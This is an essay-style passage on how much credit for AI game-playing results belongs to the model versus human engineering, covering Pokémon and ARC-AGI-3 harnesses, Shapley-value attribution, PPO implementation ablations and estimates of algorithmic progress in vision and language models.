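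To separate the three explanations, researchers could train the same network with a small and a very large compute budget, with and without a reward for BALROG-style progress, and with and without the text of the guides. If the problem was too little compute, the large budget alone should be enough to catch AutoAscend. If knowledge matters most, the guides should help even on the small budget, and their benefit should disappear in a version of NetHack with altered rules. If all eight versions stay far behind, the cause is more likely something AutoAscend's developers built that none of the three explanations covers, such as its detailed records of the game.

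## Language models playing games: the model and the code around it

Language models got further in NetHack when people gave them ready-made skills. In 2025 and 2026, people had similar disputes about how much credit the harness (the code around the model) deserved in Pokémon and in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of new puzzle games. In both cases, some tests kept the model fixed and changed only the harness.

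### What a harness does on each turn

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it needs other software to press a game's buttons. In the Pokémon games, the player explores a map, catches creatures and trains them to fight other trainers, including gym leaders who award badges. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console.

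On each turn, their harness captures the screen, enlarges the image and sends it to the model with a text map of the nearby squares. On this map, a full stop is a square the character can walk on, # is a wall and N is another character. The harness also sends the standing instructions (the system prompt) and a record of earlier play. The model replies with text that names a tool and its inputs, such as the button tool with the list A, A, DOWN. The harness presses those buttons, lets the game run for 120 frames so animations can finish, and captures the screen again.

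The model has no record of earlier turns except what the harness sends back to it. A long game produces far more text than the model can take in at once, so the harness has to drop old turns, summarise them or store notes. It may also offer skills, which are reusable routines such as a path-finder. Some tasks, such as battles, may be handled by sub-agents, which are extra calls to a language model with instructions for one kind of task.

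Some of these parts do the same job as hand-crafted features. The text map shows the model which squares are open, much as AlphaGo's input planes gave its network the number of liberties. Karten and colleagues' hand-designed expert harness also had a path-finder, a damage calculator, a chart of which types of creature beat which, and a list of objectives. The path-finder is a hand-written search. The objectives resemble reward shaping because they list intermediate steps that lead to winning. The button tool and the summaries contain no knowledge of Pokémon and would work in many other games.

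### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, runs a public stream of Claude playing Pokémon. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, the stream inspired Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, to start one for Google's Gemini. Gemini seemed far ahead when the post appeared, having taken about 68,000 actions in its current run to Claude's 215,000. But neither model read the screen well, and Gemini received more detailed text labels and a text version of a minimap.

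Google's paper on Gemini 2.5 acknowledged that the model "struggled to utilize the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen directly". *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) quotes this passage and explains that the harness copied text from the game's memory into the model's input. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, Gemini could also call on two helper agents, both instances of Gemini. About every 100 actions, the harness summarised earlier messages.

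Joel Z changed the harness during the first run and sometimes intervened, for example to limit the use of items for escaping from caves and buildings. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), his notes on the project, he said that he gave Gemini no walkthroughs and only one specific hint, that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key because of a bug in the game. He described the second run as fully autonomous. He also defended the minimap, which showed only areas Gemini had explored, arguing that people build such maps in their heads and language models could not yet do so. That is a fair reason to supply one, but it means the harness did part of the task that a human player does alone.

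Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 after 406 hours. Later that year, OpenAI's GPT-5 finished its Pokémon game in 6,470 steps. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because hours depend on how fast the model replies and how often the harness calls it, and a step may be one button press or a path-finder's walk across a whole map. Counting every button press, as Karten and colleagues do, provides a common unit but doesn't account for differences in what each model was told.

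A comparison between models is fairer when nothing else changes. Karten and colleagues ran two Gemini models on Pokémon Crystal with the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro reached comparable early milestones in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro and with about 60% fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model processes). The largest difference came at a lighthouse with pits in the floor. Gemini 3 Pro avoided the pits at first, but after running out of safer options it stepped into a pit and cleared the building. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept relying on bad assumptions and spent 16,403 turns before earning the game's Fog Badge.

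### Harnesses that the model writes

The Crystal harness had little Pokémon strategy built in. For Pokémon Blue, the developers had written specialist helpers for path-finding and boulder puzzles. Starting with the next game, Yellow Legacy, they replaced these with general tools that let Gemini define its own helper agents, write and run code, and keep notes. Gemini repeatedly rewrote its battle instructions during the final series of fights and beat the last opponent on its fourth attempt. In Crystal, it worked through a switch puzzle by writing out a truth table.

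Tools written this way can also fail badly. In Yellow Legacy, Gemini kept overshooting its target in a menu, so it deleted an existing tool to make room for a new one, then called the new tool in the wrong format. It had also written a note to itself to trust the tool's output, and it stayed stuck for 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours.

People had repaired faults like this between runs. Karten and colleagues automated the repairs with a system called Continual Harness. At regular intervals, the system makes a second call to the same model to review recent play for failures, such as walking in circles, and edit the prompt, helper agents, skills and notes. The game then continues from where it was.

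Tests of the system used Pokémon Red and Emerald and three Gemini 3 models, from the large Pro to the small Flash-Lite, with at least three runs in each condition. For Emerald, the table gives the median share of 31 milestones reached in 24 hours and the cost of using the model. The milestones end at the third gym.

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-written harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
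| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42 |
| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | At most 13%, for a similar or higher cost |

The self-written harness hardly changed how far Pro got, but it cut the cost by 40%. The Flash figure comes from the best of three versions, the one that started with a harness saved from an earlier run. The other two were less reliable. Flash-Lite did worse with the extra machinery than without it. Ready-made skills had helped a small model a great deal in NetHack, but the quality of a self-written harness depends on the model that writes it.

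The expert harness still needed the fewest button presses. Continual Harness closed more than half of the gap between the minimal harness and the expert one, and the remaining gap was mostly in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in battles that required planning over several turns. Pro's best navigation routine at first produced routes nearly 50% longer than the shortest path, but soon came within 10% of it. Pro had therefore reproduced much of what people had built into the expert path-finder.

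Even the minimal harness in these tests included the text map, which Karten and colleagues took from the emulator's memory to make up for the models' poor spatial reasoning. Their results therefore can't show how Pro would have done from the screen alone.

By mid-2026 some models no longer needed such a map. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed with a harness that gave it only images of the game, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also finished it from screenshots. These were single public runs, not experiments, but they show that models can finish the game without a text map. The map might still have saved them a good deal of time, and comparing runs with and without it would measure that.

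### Puzzle games that no model has read about

Pokémon has another weakness as a test. The games are decades old, and models' training data probably includes many guides to them, so even a model with a minimal harness benefits from a lot of human knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of games meant to avoid this. A studio made 135 games, and 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 semi-private ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition.

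Each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. The player receives no instructions, not even about the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols, and the foundation accepted a game only if at least two of ten human testers solved it completely on first sight.

The score for a level depends on how many actions the player needed:

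S = min(1.15, h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions that a fairly efficient human tester took and a is the number the program took. If the human took 10 actions and the program took 20, the program scores 0.5², or 25%. The program scores 0 on any level it doesn't finish. The test stops the program once it has taken five times as many actions as the human. Later levels count for more. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%.

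The foundation excluded harnesses built for these games from its official scores. To show how misleading such a harness could be, it published one that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. In its prompt for the official test, the foundation told the model only that it was playing a game and should win, how to reply, and that its whole reply would be carried forward to the next turn.

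In a less extreme test, the foundation hired researchers to write harnesses while they could see only three of the public games, then tested the harnesses on all 25. In a version of one game, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that gains from a specially engineered harness do not carry over to games its designers haven't seen.

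The published examples support a weaker conclusion. Neither of these games was among the three that the researchers had seen, so the gain did carry over almost completely to one new game. But the researchers could not write something that helped reliably. The 97.1% also shows that Opus 4.6 could handle the grid and the controls, but that it lacked a strategy in that game, which a person could supply.

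### What the official harness left out

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in the official test. OpenAI investigated the score and published its findings on 29 July 2026. Its models write private reasoning before they reply, and in ChatGPT that reasoning remains available to them on later turns. The ARC harness discarded it after every action, so Sol had access to its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

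OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and replacing the deletion with compaction, which summarises a conversation that has become too long. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The company had an obvious interest in a higher score and did not publish a separate score for each setting, but neither change gives the model any information about the games.

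François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can switch on. He saw a "potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought the differences were acceptable if companies report their settings and costs clearly.

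The article's headline misleadingly compared Sol's 38.3% on the public games with the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored on the semi-private games, which are harder. The official scores may not have been strictly comparable either, since The Decoder raised the possibility that ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface without features that Claude's already had.

### Astra's two scores

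On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two sets of results for it on the semi-private games, one from each of two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the thinking it chooses to write in visible notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that a company built for its own model. For Astra, these were retained private reasoning and compaction, the same two that OpenAI had switched on for Sol.

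ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
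| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two figures people usually quote, 62.7% for the Standard harness and 99.9% for the Provider Adapter, are each harness's best score and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the Provider Adapter scored 36 to 81 points higher. Extra thinking made a very large difference with the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter, partly because scores there were already close to the maximum.

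Oddly, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as it did at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. If so, keeping the private reasoning can't explain the 61.5-point gain in the last row, and most of that gain must have come from compaction. Running each setting alone would settle this.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the like-for-like comparison because every company's model is tested under the same conditions. It also expects a future general intelligence to be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The foundation now reports both scores.

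The Standard harness is the same for every model but may not suit them all equally. OpenAI trains its models with access to their private reasoning, so they have had little practice working without it. A model trained to rely on written notes would lose less performance under the Standard harness, even if it were no better at solving new problems. Christiano's proposal for chess addressed a similar problem, that a program written for one generation of hardware looks worse on another.

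OpenAI reported the higher figure, 99.9%. Its *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" and lists that score in a table beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote says that Astra ran with two changed settings that do not specifically target the benchmark. The other two models ran without those changes, so the table greatly exaggerated Astra's lead.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out and corrected the outlet's earlier coverage. It said the fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), and its co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that evidence for the label was lacking. But TNW's headline gives the model too little credit, because the same two settings had raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, and on easier games.

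An estimate exists for Sol on the same terms as Astra's higher score. A forum commenter, intenex, quotes a note on the ARC-AGI-3 scorecard that puts Sol at roughly 30% with OpenAI's harness. This is second-hand, but it fits the 25 points that Sol gained on the public games. It allows a rough two-by-two table for the semi-private ones:

| Model | Standard | Retained reasoning and compaction |
|---|---|---|
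| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About 30% (estimate) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Replacing Sol with Astra added about 55 points with the Standard harness and 70 with the other harness. Changing the harness added about 22 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. The new model therefore accounts for most of the rise from 7.8% to 99.9%, whichever change is counted first. The harness also contributed a good deal, and it helped the stronger model more.

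### Later and unofficial results

Strands Agents, which makes a general software kit for building agents, has since claimed a still larger effect, reporting 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness and basic tools, against the official 30.16%. Nobody independent seems to have confirmed this. Outside developers normally have only the public games to work with, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games as well. The public games had also been available for months, so developers had time to adjust a harness to them even without writing game-specific rules.

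ARC Prize runs a separate leaderboard for such attempts on the public games, where developers report their own scores. ARC Prize's "Human Intelligence Harness", which has as much human help as possible built in, scored 95.3% in April 2026, according to the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. DreamTeam, in which six agents with fixed roles build and revise a working model of each game, scored 38.1%. OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that ARC Prize adapted to the games and gave memory and code tools, scored 5.2%. The entries may use different language models, so the differences in score don't measure the harnesses alone. Still, OpenClaw's result suggests that general tools are of little use to a model that can't yet work out the rules.

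Adding more components doesn't always help, either. ARC Prize (2026) noted that one prize-winning program in the foundation's 2026 competition got its best score with all its extra components switched off.

### Which harnesses count as human engineering

Chollet's rule for harnesses separates game-specific parts from general ones in nearly the same way as Silver and colleagues' definition of domain knowledge, which covers only what someone has to replace for each new game. A Pokémon type chart and a strategy written for three puzzle games are game-specific. Retained reasoning and compaction are general, because OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and its coding tools.

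Compaction is still human engineering. People thought of it, built it and trained models to work with it, so Marcus would count it just as he counted tree search. Its role is closest to that of the residual networks in AlphaGo Zero, which added hundreds of Elo points without adding any knowledge of Go. Unlike a type chart, which someone has to write again for every new game, compaction needs no further work when the game changes.

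Code that the model writes is harder to classify as engineering or learning. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the searchable log that had helped GPT-5.6 in NetHack, with a sandbox where it could run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened. These programs would count as hand-crafted if a person had written them, but nobody told Astra what the game contained. It makes sense to credit the game knowledge to the model and the sandbox to people. ARC Prize adds that its human testers had no such tools, so the result reflects both the model and the tools.

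People still shape what a model writes for itself. In *Continual Harness*, a later post on ARC-AGI-3, Karten describes adapting his self-improving system from Pokémon to the puzzle games. He made it revise its harness after every lost game and every new level, and added a score from 1 to 5 for how certain each note was, so that the system would not treat guesses as rules. He did not have to write a strategy for any particular game, but he did have to work out why the system might fail at this kind of game.

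The boundary between model and harness also moves. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas will end up inside commercial models, as happened with step-by-step reasoning, which began as a way for outsiders to prompt a model and later became part of OpenAI's o1. An improvement can therefore count as a harness gain one year and a model gain the next, even if the same people thought of it.

Training can hide game-specific help inside a model in the same way. Opus 5 was the first Claude model developed after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved far less over its predecessor on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move, but it scored below its predecessor on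 one that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar puzzles. The Witness results don't establish what data Anthropic used, and Anthropic has not explained the gain. If Ning is right, part of Opus 5's 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 reflects human preparation for this kind of game, even though the official harness contained no game-specific help.

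## Methods for dividing the credit

GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score came more from the new model than from the new harness, regardless of which is counted first. Credit is often harder to divide, because different methods produce different results when the parts of a program interact.

### Why the shares need not add up

In an invented example, a backgammon program that learns from expert labels, with only raw input, has a rating of 1,500 Elo. With hand-crafted features, it reaches 1,700. If it learns from self-play instead of labels, but without the features, it reaches 1,800. With both self-play and the features, it reaches 2,300.

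The features therefore add 200 points if the developers add them first and 500 if they add them last (from 1,800 to 2,300). Self-play adds 300 points if added first and 600 if added last. Measuring each part by adding it alone leaves out the 300 points that come from the interaction between the two, while measuring each by removing it from the finished program counts those points twice.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games and averages over the possible orders. For part i out of n parts, it is

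φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of the other parts, |S| is the number of parts in it, and v(S) is the rating of a program that has only those parts. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With two parts there are only two orders, so the features get (200 + 500)/2 = 350 points and self-play gets (300 + 600)/2 = 450, for a total of 800.

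Shapley values always add up to the whole gain, and parts that contribute equally get equal credit. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, note that no other method satisfies a particular set of conditions like these. In this example, the method splits the interaction in half, giving each part 150 points. But that split is a convention, since the four ratings don't show that each part deserves half.

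The answer also depends on the baseline. Suppose the researcher starts from an untrained network instead of one that has learned from labels. The untrained network plays at random with or without the features, so both versions have a rating of, say, 500. The features add nothing if they are added before self-play and 500 points if they are added after it, for a Shapley value of 250. Self-play adds 1,300 points without the features or 1,800 with them, for a value of 1,550. The features' share falls from 44% to 14%, although the finished program is the same.

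Regrouping the parts also changes the answer. Self-play needs a supply of games and a rule for learning from them. If the researcher counts these as two parts, each useless without the other, there are three parts in all and six possible orders. The features add 500 points in the two orders where they come last and 200 in the other four, for an average of 300. The games and the learning rule average 250 each, so self-play's total rises from 450 to 500 only because it is counted as two parts.

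Whether two parts seem to reinforce each other can depend on the unit. Against an opponent rated 1,500, the four programs would score about 50%, 76%, 85% and 99%. In percentage points, the features alone add 26 and self-play alone adds 35, but together they add only 49. The two parts reinforced each other in Elo but seem to overlap in percentage points, because no program can score more than 100%. In Tesauro's two-by-two table for backgammon, the interaction is small on either scale.

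An exact Shapley value also requires a version of the program for every combination of parts. Six parts have 64 combinations, and Wu's ablations of KataGo covered only seven of them.

### Testing every combination

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the factors being studied. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) ran one on PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm OpenAI used for OpenAI Five, and its predecessor TRPO to find out why PPO got better results.

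Both algorithms adjust a policy, which gives each possible action a probability. They try to keep each adjustment small, because experience gathered with the old policy is a poor guide to a very different one. TRPO limits the average difference between the old and new probabilities. PPO instead uses the ratio between the new and old probabilities of the action the agent took:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

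PPO divides an action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and clips this ratio to a narrow range around 1. If the range is 0.8 to 1.2 and the old policy chose a successful action half the time, raising that action's probability above 0.60 does not improve PPO's objective any further.

The standard PPO program combined clipping, which researchers widely believed explained PPO's advantage, with nine smaller changes that the original paper barely described or left out. These included rescaling rewards, gradually lowering the learning rate and using a special method to set the network's starting weights. The TRPO program that people used for comparison had none of the nine changes.

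Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without such implementation choices. The tasks were not games but simulated robots that learn to walk or hop. For each average reward in the table, they trained at least 80 agents:

| Task | TRPO, without choices | TRPO, with choices | PPO, without choices | PPO, with choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
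| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

Earlier comparisons tested PPO with the implementation choices against TRPO without them. In this comparison, PPO leads by 501 points on Walker2d. Averaging over the two orders, as in the backgammon example, credits 408 of those points to the implementation choices and 93 to the algorithm. On Hopper, the split is 397 to 73. On Humanoid, PPO leads by 220 points and the split is 288 to −68, so the implementation choices get more than 100% of the credit.

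Engstrom and colleagues wrote that once the implementation choices are the same, the algorithm doesn't seem to have a significant effect. This is too strong for Humanoid, where TRPO beat PPO by 224 points when both used such choices, far more than the uncertainty in either score. But the comparison gave TRPO an advantage, because the researchers searched for its best combination of choices and added a new one, while PPO used the standard set.

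They also removed the clipping that PPO is known for and kept the best combination of implementation choices. This version did about as well as standard PPO on Humanoid but clearly worse on Walker2d. On all three tasks, it beat the version that had clipping without those implementation choices.

To find out which details mattered, Engstrom and colleagues tested four of them in all 16 combinations on two of the tasks. Rescaling rewards, lowering the learning rate and setting the starting weights each made a clear difference. They lacked the resources to test all nine details this way, which would have meant 512 combinations.

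The percentages may not hold for Dota 2, which is very different from controlling a simulated robot. But the general pattern fits the results on Atari, where a retuned Rainbow performed about as well as a newer system. Choices like these are human engineering even though they contain no knowledge of the task, and readers can easily mistake their effect for that of the algorithm's main idea.

### Converting gains into computing power

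One can't directly compare Elo points with Atari scores or robot rewards. Compute-equivalent gain (CEG) gives them a common unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it by measuring how well a model does with an improvement after training with an amount of computing C. They then estimate C′, the amount that a model without the improvement would need to do equally well, and divide:

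CEG = C′ / C

In one conversion, Davidson and colleagues compared GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, with Toolformer, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters that can use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. Toolformer did better on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about time. They estimated that GPT-3's training had used 20 times as much compute, so the tools helped more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching Toolformer to use them took only about 0.1% of its original training compute.

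The factor applies only to those tests. On a set of question-answering tests, the model that Toolformer beat had used only seven times as much computing. Another technique, training a model on examples of people following instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and none on many other language tests. Davidson and colleagues took all their figures from other people's papers, where the models often differed in more than the improvement. They therefore had little confidence in any single estimate but thought the estimates were informative as a group.

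The same method would work for a game harness. For GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a researcher would measure how much more training the model would need to score as well without retained reasoning and compaction as it did with them. Extra training may never make up for a missing part, in which case the compute-equivalent gain is undefined, however useful the part is.

### Why the gain depends on scale

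A gain measured on small models may not hold for large ones. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) therefore express the gain from a new training method as a function f(C) instead of a single number. If the old method uses an amount of computing C, the new one matches it with C/f(C). A single number is enough only if f(C) is the same for every C.

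They tested this on two designs for language models, the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. For each, they trained a range of small models and fitted a curve to the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text:

L = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model can avoid. The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the transformer, so the transformer improves faster as computing grows. Setting the two losses equal makes f(C) proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28. Each tenfold increase in computing therefore nearly doubles the transformer's advantage.

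In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was a factor of 7.9 at an easy target and 29 at a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that at the computing budgets of 2023, even an early form of the transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. The transformer's contribution therefore depends on the target and the computing budget. Christiano designed his two chess matches to detect this kind of dependence.

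The researchers then estimated that training methods had improved by a total factor of 3,360 over the LSTM by 2023. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that improvement came from two changes whose value grows with the amount of computing used: the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. The remaining changes together contributed a factor of 2.6.

The choice of baseline has a large effect here too. Suppose a company uses the same improved transformer every year but trains it with more and more computing. Its efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, but stays at a constant factor of 2 compared with an ordinary transformer. Both figures are correct, although nobody has improved the method.

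Gundlach and colleagues also found that gains from separate tests don't multiply. The product of the individual gains was 21.7, but the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain. The same may be true of KataGo's speedups.

The estimates for 2023 are extrapolated from models with at most 29 million parameters. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the total of 3,360 could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The experiments also covered only a few innovations and none from after 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 blog post, allows roughly another factor of 2 for the techniques they left out. Its author admits to having no experience of training language models, but Gundlach and colleagues also say that their tests were not exhaustive. The omissions weaken their estimate of how much the many small improvements contributed. They matter less for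 the finding about scale, which needs only two methods that improve at different rates.

### Splitting progress into compute, data and algorithms

Experiments like these are expensive, so other researchers have estimated shares of the credit from the published results of existing models. Erdil and Besiroglu did this for about a hundred image-recognition models, all tested on ImageNet. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's accuracy from its training compute, the number of training images and the year of publication, which stands in for better algorithms. They then changed these three inputs from the values for AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, to those for a later model, and used Shapley values to average each input's effect over the six possible orders in which the inputs could be changed.

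Epoch AI's summary of the study gives rough shares of 45% for computing, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. The shares vary a good deal depending on which models are compared. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, algorithms get 65% of the credit and computing gets 35%. From AlexNet to the later ViT-H/14, algorithms and computing get about 44% each, and data gets 12%.

A simpler method is to fix a level of accuracy and measure how much less computing newer models need to reach it. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold reduction for AlexNet's level between 2012 and 2019. Erdil and Besiroglu showed that the rate of progress calculated this way can vary by a factor of about ten depending on the level chosen. An old design can reach an easy level with slightly more computing, which makes algorithms seem unimportant. If the level is hard, the old design may never reach it, so algorithms seem to explain almost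 everything.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a similar approach to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They began with a standard formula for the loss:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. To represent better algorithms, they let both resources become more effective every year:

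N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates of improvement. They estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a likely range of 5 to 14 months.

Ho and colleagues nevertheless concluded that greater computing power had contributed more than better algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues summarize the study's result as a factor of 22,000 for algorithms and about ten million for computing. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little under 40% for algorithms and a little over 60% for computing. The quantity of data is not counted separately, because training on more text takes more computing and so counts as computing.

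### When better data counts as a better algorithm

In both studies, "algorithms" covers everything that improved from year to year apart from the amounts of computing and data. If researchers choose better training text, the formula counts the resulting gain as algorithmic. Anson Ho, who co-led the language-model study, warns in a recent newsletter post for Epoch AI that much of the progress people call algorithmic may come from better data.

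Ho's best guess is that the computing needed for a given capability falls about tenfold each year. Almost six years passed between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, so the later model should have been about a million times as efficient. Yet their algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. Ho thinks better data and the scale effects that Gundlach and colleagues found both played a part, but isn't sure they fully explain it. He also accepts the criticism that his own study assumed all laboratories had equally good methods in any given year. Without that assumption, progress might have been up to nine times slower.

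Ho's argument about data draws on *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025). Millidge observes that the language model Qwen3 has almost the same design and training method as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to training on more text, and on text that better matches the tasks models are tested on. He presents this as a judgement from experience and proposes testing it by training old and new designs on both old and new data.

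Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired each of seven model designs with each of seven public text collections, which represented the state of the art at different times from 2019 to 2025. At their largest computing budget, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better models a factor of 3.7.

Those factors multiply to about 44, but Patel and Han measured a combined gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over the six years. The two kinds of improvement therefore seem to overlap. Patel and Han nevertheless describe them as mostly independent, because a simple sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in test scores. That result came from one training run for each combination.

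They also warn that their models were very small. Poor text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity, so data quality may matter less for a large one. Much of the work on model design also went into making large training runs possible, and a test on small models can't measure that benefit.

Attributing part of a program's success to "better data" leaves open whether people or the program deserve the credit, because either can improve the data. AlphaGo Zero's training data improved because the program played better. Web text improves because people write better filters, and companies pay experts to write questions and answers. Millidge compares this to the era of expert systems, when programmers coded specialists' knowledge directly.

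### Skill relative to priors and experience

These methods all divide up a performance score. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet instead proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which is how he defined intelligence. He argued that skill alone is a poor sign of intelligence, because a developer can get as much skill as they want on a task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or practice. The measure therefore has to account for the system's priors (what it starts with), its experience, and how far the tasks go beyond that experience. By this measure, if two systems have similar priors and practice, the one that becomes more skilful is more intelligent.

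By this standard, AlphaStar's high rating would be less impressive because the system learned from 971,000 human replays and 44 days of league play. EfficientZero would get credit for learning from only two hours of play. Experience is fairly easy to count, whether in games, frames or, as in ARC-AGI-3, actions.

Priors are much harder to measure, and the amount of code is a poor guide. Stockfish's developers deleted a quarter of their code and lost about 2 Elo points, while a convolutional layer takes a few lines and may have been essential to AlphaGo Zero. The relevant quantity is how much of the solution a prior supplies, which depends on the task. Chollet's formal definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that can produce it. No general procedure can find that length, so any practical measurement would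 be an estimate.

The line between priors and experience is also unclear. A language model was probably trained on guides to NetHack before its first game. That training counts as a prior if the measurement starts with the first move, but as an enormous amount of experience if it starts before training. Canaan and colleagues raised the same problem with human players' experience of similar games.

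Efficiency also needs a definition, because the choice of unit could change how programs rank. A program may need very little practice but a great deal of computing for each hour of it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, asks what "efficiency" means in his definition. One speaker accepts that acquiring skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that.

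### Engineering effort, the least measured input

A list of priors shows what people built into a program, but not how much work it took. Davidson and colleagues estimated how much computing each improvement took, but left out human labour. The formulas for vision and language models have no term for labour either, so any effect it has is counted under other terms.

Computing is easy to record because machines log it and companies pay for it. Few teams publish the hours they spent on a reward function, or on the ideas that failed before one worked. Experience from earlier projects, such as the knowledge of Go that Brundage pointed to at DeepMind, is even harder to measure.

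Some engineering effort is also counted as computing power. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity. When it buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck and the figure drops to 40%, until its engineers bring it back to 60%. To an outsider, the company has more computing power and the same algorithms. If the engineers report their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, anyone who multiplies that by the growth in computing power will count the engineers' work twice. Most of OpenAI's work on Dota 2 similarly went into achieving scale.

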